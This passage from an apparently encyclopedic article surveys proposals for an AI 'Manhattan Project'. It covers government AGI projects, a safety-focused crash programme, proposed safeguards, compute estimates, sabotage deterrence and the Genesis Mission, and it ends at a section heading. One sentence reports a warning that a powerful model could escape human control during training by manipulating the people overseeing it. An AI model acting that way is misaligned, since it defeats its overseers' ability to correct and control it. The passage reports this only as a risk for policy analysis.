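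### Proposals to build it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he compares the change of mood he expects with March 2020, when American politicians went within weeks from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down the country and appropriating trillions of dollars. He thinks a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, could have a similar effect. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, Congress would pay for an enormous cluster of chips, and the companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. He expects their relationship with the government to resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Defense Department, so the government would not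 have to own them.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also gives reasons for wanting such a project. He doubts that any company can protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from Chinese intelligence. He thinks no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies can't easily slow down for safety, whereas a single project with a lead could use some of that time for precautions. If the project is inevitable, he writes, "earlier seems better". This makes his forecast a recommendation as well, since officials who believe it have a reason to start now. He admits he is not confident a government would handle the safety decisions well.

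His deadline has not passed, but as of December 2026 the companies have not merged and still train the leading models as competitors.

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar idea the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Besides calling for a race to AGI, the Commission asked Congress for two measures. One was "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so that they could work "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The other was a "DX Rating", the highest priority rating, for AI supplies.

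The priority rating is the part of the recommendation closest to what Groves had in the 1940s. The recommendation names no single head, laboratory or sum of money, and it sets no safety conditions. It leaves the work with private companies and doesn't specify who would own the result, whereas DuPont had to hand its patents to the government.

### A crash programme on safety

Samuel Hammond's proposal of May 2023 for the Foundation for American Innovation is much more detailed. His project would have five functions:

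- bring together the heads of the top AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- speed up the construction of government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- "compel the participating companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research", and require them to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
- give academic and other outside scientists access to large models so that they can study how these work inside;
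- train models for the government's own use, which would protect its data and limit its dependence on companies.

Hammond would sort research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work, which he thinks would cover virtually all existing products. Companies working on models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. They could do the most dangerous research only in the government's data centres. Training computation could serve as a rough dividing line, which officials would lower if developers found more efficient methods.

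Hammond's proposal aims to improve safety by building very capable AI. He wants the government to fund "models far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it has reason to think dangerous. Scientists could then learn what such models can do years before companies sell them. They could also deliberately train models to behave badly, which he considers too risky for a private company, or accept a less efficient model because it is easier to understand. He contrasts this with a pause in research, noting that the original Manhattan Project sought to master atomic weapons rather than slow their construction.

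He accepts that one of these experiments might produce a superintelligence. He would rather find out under controlled conditions, and says the results might supply a "non-speculative basis for shutting it all down". This depends on the controls working, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training ends, for example by manipulating the people who oversee it. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would do little to prevent that.

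Others have since used the comparison to argue for AI safety, without adopting Hammond's plan to build ahead of the market. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) describes arguing at a policy summit in Ottawa in November for a Manhattan Project-scale response to the growing risks of AI.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has put AGI development under its direct control, probably to build AGI before its adversaries do. She agrees that democracies must stop autocracies from using AI to dominate the world, but doubts that racing will necessarily prevent this. She therefore argues that the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, remain able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what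 happens after it succeeds.

Her seven safety features are:

- reporting rules and emergency channels that carry warnings from technical staff to the leadership;
- "clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt";
- a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint;
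- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises;
- a team that develops ways to check compliance with a possible international agreement;
- limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

Under the reporting rules, technical teams would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, as well as after each set increase in computation and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC started in 1959 and in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who objected to a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute.

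These measures would have remedied some of the Manhattan Project's faults. Szilard's petition never reached Truman, and work continued after Germany was beaten because nobody was responsible for asking whether it should. But the stopping rule depends on measurements that researchers do not yet have. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies often leave their own danger thresholds vague and that the science of testing AI models is still immature. She wants the project to set cautious thresholds while it develops better tests. A board that thought China was close behind would be under great pressure to relax the thresholds.

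### How much computing a national project could buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the funding for such a project could buy. Berg and Ho wrote it in July 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government starts, that pools private chips, and that spends a share of GDP similar to what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme spent at its peak. They don't recommend or predict such a project.

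At its peak, the Manhattan Project received 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which would have been about $122 billion in 2025. NASA received 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at the larger sum, followed by a training run of 100 days.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Annual spending | $244 billion |
| Amount left for hardware after 20% for other costs | $195 billion |
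| Three years of purchases, with 30% more computing per dollar each year | Equivalent to $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Speed bought, at 22 billion operations per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
| Doubling for less precise arithmetic, then counting 40% of the theoretical speed | 1.4 × 10²² operations per second |
| Running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

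The same calculation at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP gives about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, half the earlier estimate. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the larger of the two runs would be nearly 6,000 times as big.

Berg and Ho check this estimate with a second method. They extend the trend in sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and suppose that one project obtains most of the chips in the United States. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. A run of that size would be about 500 times the largest they knew of, for xAI's Grok 3, and would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

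Berg and Ho find that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could gather enough of this in one place by giving its own orders priority. They conclude that chips would hold the project back more than power would.

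The power estimate is probably too low. Berg and Ho assume that the chips do useful arithmetic at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and they seem to cut the electricity by the same proportion. But chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of power. Without that cut, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity. The true figure is likely to be between their estimate and 18.5 gigawatts, so a shortage of electricity could well delay the run.

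Time could be a problem even with enough power. Developers usually carry out smaller trials before a much larger training run, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that more money can't easily speed these up. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt the government to start such a project, would interrupt the supply of chips. They leave out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices.

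### Private spending has passed both historical peaks

Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invested about $342 billion in AI and data centres in 2025, according to Data & Society (2026). As a share of GDP, this was nearly three times the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak and 40 percent above Apollo's.

In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Americans spent about a third more on building private data centres in the first seven months of that year than in the same months of 2025, excluding the chips inside them. The newspaper also reports a projection published by the Brookings Institution that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, nine times the Manhattan Project's share in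 its peak year.

Training runs have almost certainly not become as large as the one Berg and Ho describe. Companies rarely disclose the size of their runs, but Epoch's earlier work considered whether they could keep growing fourfold each year. If that growth continued after Grok 3, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a thirtieth of the run in the table. The difference is partly because several companies split the chips, and partly because they use many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

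A government's main contribution could therefore be to pool chips in one project rather than to add money. Berg and Ho's figure of $244 billion a year is close to what American companies would spend on chips anyway if the trend continued. They estimate that pooling the chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year. But the government would have to take those chips from paying customers and competing research teams, a cost to the economy that the Manhattan Project's budget never had to include.

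Private spending weakens Hammond's plan more than it weakens the plan to race. When he wrote, the highest estimate for GPT-4's training cost was $200 million, so he could reasonably expect "several billion dollars" to put government scientists years ahead of the market. That sum is one or two percent of what five companies invested in 2025. It could still pay for the tests and the study of models' inner workings that companies neglect. But to see dangerous abilities before the companies do, the government would have to spend on their scale or require them to give its scientists early access.

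### Five differences, seven years later

Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, lists the main differences between AI and the bomb project. AI budgets were far smaller then, but people were already calling for a crash effort. Martin and Halina worried that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project gave such proposals the unearned authority of a famous success. Some of their points hold up better today than others. A project to build AI also faces different problems from a project to make it safe.

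| The Manhattan Project's advantage | For a project to build AI in 2026 | For a project to make AI safe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists had already done the hard scientific work | Partly available: more computing has reliably produced more capable models, though nobody fully understands why | Missing: no accepted theory explains how to align a superintelligence |
| The technical problem was narrow, with a clear test of success | Missing for AGI as a whole | Missing, and a failed test could be a disaster |
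| War and emigration from Europe brought the experts together | Missing: they work for competing companies | Missing, unless the government compels them to cooperate |
| It had unprecedented funds | Available, mostly from private investors | Available for research; not enough for the largest models |
| Fear of a Nazi bomb drove people on | Depends on whether China is racing | Depends on how many people accept that the danger is real |

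Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came near "Manhattan-like numbers", which is no longer true. They also thought that a crash programme would be risky in a field whose principles were unknown or changing. This is now a weaker argument against building more capable AI, because developers have since done so without first understanding intelligence. It is still a strong reason not to expect a crash programme to solve alignment by a set date.

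### One weapon or a general-purpose technology

Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with nuclear weapons. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, people disagreed about who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* also uses electricity to argue, against Aschenbrenner, that a technology can be vital to national security without the state taking over its development. Armies need electricity for every tank and missile and for the factories that make them, but there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity.

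Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government kept the weapons, and private companies later built nuclear power stations. Boeing likewise made bombers for the military and then used the technology in its first jet airliner. He expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed.

The case for a Manhattan Project to win an AI race assumes that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this would happen only if superintelligence brought a very rapid leap in military capability and could also undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI makes a country stronger only gradually, as it spreads through the economy, they argue that other countries can keep up.

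The Commission doesn't explain in its recommendation why anyone should race to build AGI, which it defines as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to most definitions of superintelligence. Electricity is a better comparison for more ordinary AI, and the country that uses the technology widely may gain more than the one that invents it. This seriously weakens the case for a race. It is a much weaker objection to Hammond's proposal, which would leave nearly all commercial AI alone and concentrate on the most dangerous models.

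### Private ownership

Tooze objects to the whole picture of scientists and soldiers serving a state. In a Financial Times article of October 2026, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he argues that the main difference is in political economy. The government directed and paid for the original project, although American companies profited from nuclear weapons, on which the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) between 1940 and 1996. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, funded first with technology companies' own cash and increasingly with money from Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of disaster, people immediately suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their market position.

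Daniel Poneman made part of this argument two years earlier in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He points out that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector, and that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

Supporters of a government project reply that the Manhattan Project also relied on companies, and that Aschenbrenner's model of defence contracting would let AI companies keep their staff and shareholders. Alternatively, they say, the state could buy the companies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes public ownership of the two companies' product-oriented work if investors decide that they will never make enough money.

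Neither answer fully restores the position the government held in the 1940s. DuPont knew little about plutonium before Groves hired it, and it agreed to leave the business after the war. An AI company already has the models and expects to make large profits from them, so the government would have to bargain with it, pay for it or force it to comply. Nationalisation would be cheapest after a crash, but by then the urgency that justified a Manhattan Project might also have faded.

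Private ownership also makes AI development harder to stop. In the newsletter *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI development might cause one. According to Data & Society, US output would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing. The pause rules that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would therefore meet resistance from investors as well as generals. A project to win the AI race would need the companies' cooperation, which generous contracts might secure, but a safety project might have to order them to act against their own interests.

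### The missing finish line

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, and everyone at the 1945 desert test knew that the bomb had worked. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* notes that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. A country that reaches some agreed level of AGI a few months early might therefore find that little has changed.

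People who favour a race would reply that the goal is a decisive strategic advantage, whatever the system is called. This reply is consistent, but it again assumes a sudden leap in capabilities, and Katzke and Futerman argue that control is hardest to keep when capabilities increase extremely fast. They take no position on how likely developers are to lose control, but a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. This danger grows with the size of the advantage that the race is meant to secure.

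A safety project doesn't need an endpoint as definite as the Manhattan Project's. Hammond's would produce knowledge about dangerous systems, which is useful even if nobody ever declares the problem solved. It is harder for officials to decide whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's staff to make an affirmative case for safety at each stage, but they have no equivalent of the Trinity test that would show whether a system is safe without risking the disaster they are trying to avoid.

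### A target for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the Commission's plan would provoke an attack. They imagine the government sending chips to a compound in the American desert, staffed by leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily observe the compound. China would fear both an American victory and an American loss of control, and could not safely wait for either to happen.

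"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation deterred both sides from launching a nuclear attack. In the AI version, the threat of sabotage deters states from bidding for sole control of superintelligence. Rivals can stop an attempt before it succeeds by hacking a training run to degrade it or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. The paper notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Allies had gone further in the Second World War and sabotaged Germany's heavy water supply.

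Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might judge a limited strike less dangerous than doing nothing, particularly if it could use conventional weapons or hacking. A racing state could avoid this risk only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could still win. They think a project of the necessary scale probably could not be kept secret.

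Aschenbrenner accepts that rivals might attack the data centres and treats this as a reason for government involvement, since companies can't defend them against a state. Another possible reply is that private data centres are already exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence. If a large and visible project invites sabotage, it is not obvious why these projects have not been sabotaged.

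The most likely explanation is that a rival would learn more about American intentions from a declared government project than from a company that sells its models to the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would alarm other nations, because they could see it as a programme for extremely threatening weapons and the government might even describe it that way. If this explanation is right, the announced purpose matters as well as the facilities, and the Commission chose about the most alarming purpose it could have.

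A safety project like the one Hammond proposes would have the same weakness. Sealed government data centres holding the world's most powerful models would look the same from a satellite whatever the scientists inside were doing, and a Chinese official would have only Washington's word that they were studying the danger. The government could reduce the suspicion by admitting inspectors or excluding its armed forces, but inspectors would weaken the secrecy that protects the models from theft. A programme that studied models that companies had already built would give rivals much less cause for alarm.

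### Starting the race it assumes

*Against racing to AGI* identifies a further assumption, that another country is already racing or soon will be. Without such a rival, the United States has no urgent need to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The original Manhattan Project also began largely from fear of a rival's progress, in that case towards a German bomb, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) calls that fear mistaken.

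Katzke and Futerman use game theory to explain why a false belief could become true. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. Each state would most like both to hold back, because even the winner of a race would risk war and loss of control, but it would race if it expected its rival to. Arms races are often described as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by arming no matter what the other does.

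Whether a state races can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a state gives 3 points to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a race between both and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival is racing, restraint is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so restraint is better as long as *q* is below one half. These scores are only an illustration, but with any scores in the same order, a state that prefers mutual restraint will still race if *q* is high enough. An official American Manhattan Project would raise China's estimate of *q*, and China's response would then seem to confirm American suspicions.

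Advocates of a race can fairly answer that American and Chinese companies were already competing before the Commission reported. China's leaders would also have good reason to keep a programme secret. If the United States held back because it wrongly assumed that China was doing the same, it would end up with the worst of the four outcomes. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a system of verification, so that neither side has to guess whether the other is holding back.

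Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. The investment figures make this doubtful. Companies now train leading models and serve ordinary customers with the same kinds of chips, often in the same data centres, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They argue more persuasively that announcing a race would do harm than that two suspicious governments could easily prove they were not running one.

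This is the most damaging objection to a capability project, because the project would help cause the danger that is supposed to justify it. The objection applies less to safety research, since findings about alignment make nobody else less secure. Safety researchers still have to consider the name, because a foreign government that hears "Manhattan Project" will probably think of Hiroshima before it learns what the programme does.

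### Who would be in command

Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. An American president can alone order the use of nuclear weapons. The heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic likewise decide individually to release models that could eventually harm millions of people, though less directly, if others use them to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it.

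She thinks analysts have neglected two other parts of the comparison: nuclear and AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. In her view, examining all three shows that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. That is hard to combine with a race, because the purpose of a race is to save time.

Her point about sole authority also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments. He wants the government in charge because its courts, laws and divided powers have restrained it for centuries, while an AI company's special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. But his own model is nuclear weapons, for which the American chain of command ends with the president alone. A government project could move the decision from a chief executive to a president who is no more obliged to consult anyone.

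Aschenbrenner notes that Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project, says the government should probably not repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such checks would last if the project succeeded, because whoever controlled a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also have unprecedented power at home. They also argue that a race would encourage the government to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public debate.

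Sharing control of a national AI project with other democracies would solve some of its problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate projects, national projects and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Corporate projects are the most feasible because several already exist. A national project would let one country make decisions that could affect all of humanity, and would tempt it to deploy systems quickly for its own advantage. Several accountable governments would have a better claim to make such decisions, but China would have little reason to find an alliance of its rivals less threatening than a national project.

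The one similarity Martin and Halina see between AI and the Manhattan Project is the researchers' lack of control. The bomb's makers had little say over its use, and Martin and Halina expect the same of AI researchers. This applies equally to a safety programme, whose scientists might find that a system was too dangerous to use but have no authority to stop it. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would give technical experts a legal power to refuse, which Franck and Szilard never had.

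## The Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme likened to the Manhattan Project

The Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, is the closest the US government has come to an official AI Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Genesis uses some of the same laboratories as the wartime project, and officials justify it by citing a similar rivalry, but it has a tiny fraction of that project's funding, no single commander and no power to compel anyone.

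### What Trump ordered

Trump opens the order by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, but he gives the mission a narrower task. Researchers are to train AI models for particular sciences on the government's scientific data, which he calls the world's largest such collection. They are also to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research.

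Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has to build the American Science and Security Platform, the system they will work on. It is meant to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and secure cloud computing with AI models, public and private data, and robotic laboratories in which AI can direct experiments. A chemist looking for a cheaper way to extract rare-earth metals, for example, could in principle have a model propose molecules, simulate them and send the best to a robot for testing.

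Wright runs the mission within his department, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs it. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

Trump gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify available computing, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, Wright was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. He also had to send the president a progress report after a year.

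The department may sign research agreements with companies, and it must write standard terms for sharing data and models. Outside users must pass vetting and follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Trump did not specify an amount of funding. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and in seven places the order makes the work conditional on that funding.

### The first year

By March 2026 the Department of Energy had more than 20 challenges and was inviting teams to compete for $293 million, according to Tech Policy Press. It received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), and chose 278 projects in July. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofit organisations.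 The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, which helped bring the first-year total to 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a detailed simulation of an experimental fusion device and a plan to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. Most teams have had less than six months, so it is too early to tell whether they are doing science faster.

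Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies committed $2.4 billion to the mission in October, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). By late November, the total had reached $2.5 billion and about 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium, up from about 40 in July. The companies are giving computing time and access to models rather than cash, and these probably cost them less to provide than the stated value.

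The platform exists, but how well it works is harder to establish. Early in 2026 Gil told the news site FedScoop that the department would show a "minimum viable product", a basic first version, later in the year. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the department has since unveiled the platform. It is unclear whether the department had also demonstrated it on one of the challenges by August, which is harder than unveiling it. Trump required Wright only to "seek to" do so, if funding allowed, so Wright could hardly miss the deadline formally. Gil also told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to get datasets into a form AI can use. That is a serious gap, because data was supposed to be the government's special contribution.

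### What Congress was willing to pay

Most of the early money came from the department's ordinary budget and the laboratories' own research funds, according to the think tank IFP. A budget law passed before the order added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for a shared science cloud, a consortium building AI models, and related projects, FedScoop reports.

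For the 2027 fiscal year the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the money would have come from unspent infrastructure funds. The House Appropriations Committee left out the funding in April and did not mention the office in its report. Both chambers have rejected the request, according to Wilkinson. In November Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Congress had not settled the matter by early December, and the department was running at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

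The administration wanted to cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.139 billion, but the House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion and named Genesis among the AI efforts it meant to support. Its members seem to have preferred to fund Genesis through an established research budget rather than give it a large budget of its own.

The largest public funding figure is the "more than $5 billion" that Kratsios announced in July on behalf of more than 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so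 much of the $5 billion is likely to be money the agencies have moved from other research.

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. His denial is hard to accept in full, because the department's budget request shows that the administration intended at least some scientists to lose money while Genesis gained support. The request proposed a 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research, and the Congressional Research Service quotes its explanation that the plan "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". The House committee would reverse most of that cut.

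### Genesis beside the wartime project

The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have been about $122 billion in 2025, some 24 times the agencies' entire commitment to Genesis.

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb, before Germany had one | Twice the productivity of American science within a decade |
| Public money | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | About 0.016% of GDP, even if agencies spend all $5 billion in one year |
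| Command | One Army officer | The energy secretary and the science adviser, with agencies that keep their own budgets |
| Compulsion | Compulsory land purchase; top priority for materials | None; companies volunteer |
| Secrecy | Most of Congress did not know | Public awards and budget debates; restrictions on sensitive data |
| Ownership | DuPont gave its patents to the government | The department must write a policy |

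Officials adopted the goal of doubling productivity after the executive order was issued, along with a set of aims for quantum computing. They have no equivalent of a test explosion to show when they have reached it. Wright has to report publications among other results, but counting them would be a poor substitute because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not anyone has learned more.

Groves also built several plants at once, but his separation methods were all ways of getting the same explosive, so the project could succeed even if some of them failed. Genesis's projects have different goals, and a breakthrough in fusion would not help a team that had failed to predict the structure of RNA. Genesis is better described as a collection of research grants with shared computing. Gil calls it "a decade-long endeavor", which is reasonable for science but too long for a crash programme.

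DuPont worked at cost on the Manhattan Project, whereas Genesis partners contribute in the hope of future revenue, according to Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. A company that lends its model to thousands of scientists may well expect them to pay for it later. The government gets the help cheaply, but it cannot order companies to stay or to work on problems that don't interest them. The parties also have to decide who owns a discovery made using a private model and public data. Trump told the department to write rules on ownership, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments.

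The two projects are nearly opposites on secrecy. Trump asked Kratsios to look for ways to collaborate with other countries. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that in August the department sought advice on building open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unlike during the Manhattan Project, members of Congress knew what Genesis was, and they turned down the main request.

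The national laboratories are the strongest link between Genesis and the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge grew out of the wartime sites. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, named after one of the physicists who advised on the bomb's use, leads a Genesis team that will use AI to design and run particle accelerators. Groves had to build his main sites from nothing, while Wright inherited laboratories with supercomputers, experienced staff and long practice in handling secrets. He also inherited radioactive waste, including at Hanford, where the cleanup received $3.225 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly seven times what the Senate's appropriators proposed for Genesis.

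### Reasons for the comparison, and replies

Officials defend the comparison mainly by pointing to China. At an event in April, Gil warned against the United States falling behind China in using AI for scientific discovery, Tech Policy Press reports. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes Genesis as "marshalling the full resources of our nation". Gil has also described the programme more modestly. "Ultimately, we're doing this not because we're AI lovers," he said, calling AI "a tool" for doing better science, the American Institute of Physics reports.

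His modest account fits the programme better. Trump compared only the urgency and ambition of the two efforts, so Genesis's different structure is a weak objection to the comparison. But the administration's budget request doesn't show wartime urgency. It sought $1.2 billion for the new office and an increase of $7.063 billion for nuclear weapons.

Critics have mostly objected to the cuts accompanying Genesis rather than to the mission itself. Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the mission but warned that cuts to the Department of Energy would harm it, according to AIP. Lockwood, a commentator on the order, goes too far in arguing that its list of priority fields, which runs from manufacturing to semiconductors, implicitly "de-emphasizes all basic sciences". The list was never exclusive, and one of the October awards went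 to an MIT-led team studying the basic building blocks of matter. The proposed cuts to biology and environmental science are better evidence for Lockwood's worry than the wording of the order.

Tooze's objection that private companies now own and finance AI also applies to Genesis, which depends on models that its partners developed for their own customers. Half a billion dollars a year would not change who leads the field.

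### What the order provides on AI risk

The order contains almost nothing on the dangers that lead people to call for an AI safety project. The word "risk" appears only in phrases about cybersecurity and other security measures. Wright's annual report must cover six subjects, including computing, training and scientific results, but safety is not one of them. The rules on vetting, classified information and exports would make it harder for spies to steal data or for strangers to misuse the platform, but they would not reveal whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether an agent is doing what its users intend.

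This omission matters more because Trump wants Genesis to go beyond helping scientists analyse data and have AI agents direct experiments in robotic laboratories, with biotechnology among his priority fields. The order has to operate within current law, so existing laboratory safety rules still apply, but legislators wrote most of those laws for human experimenters. The department has the secure computing and the staff experienced with dangerous materials that Hammond's safety project would need. Using them to study risky models would take a new instruction from the president and probably more money from Congress.

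Genesis is not an attempt to build superintelligence either, although its recent publicity might suggest otherwise. In July the Department of Energy wrote of "AI-enabled" research, but by October it was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" for much the same work, including software for mapping underground heat and designing microchips. Officials in Beijing who read about a new Manhattan Project for Super Intelligence could easily conclude that Washington had begun the race the 2024 commission asked for, even though most of the money was going to university scientists and national laboratories.

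## Attempts to control atomic energy internationally, and AI proposals based on them

People who want to restrain AI draw more on what governments did after the Manhattan Project than on the project itself. In 1946 the United States proposed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international authority, but the talks failed within months. Governments later settled for two weaker arrangements that still exist. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, in 1957 and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. AI proposals borrow from the 1946 plan and from both later arrangements.

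### From Bohr's warning to the Baruch Plan

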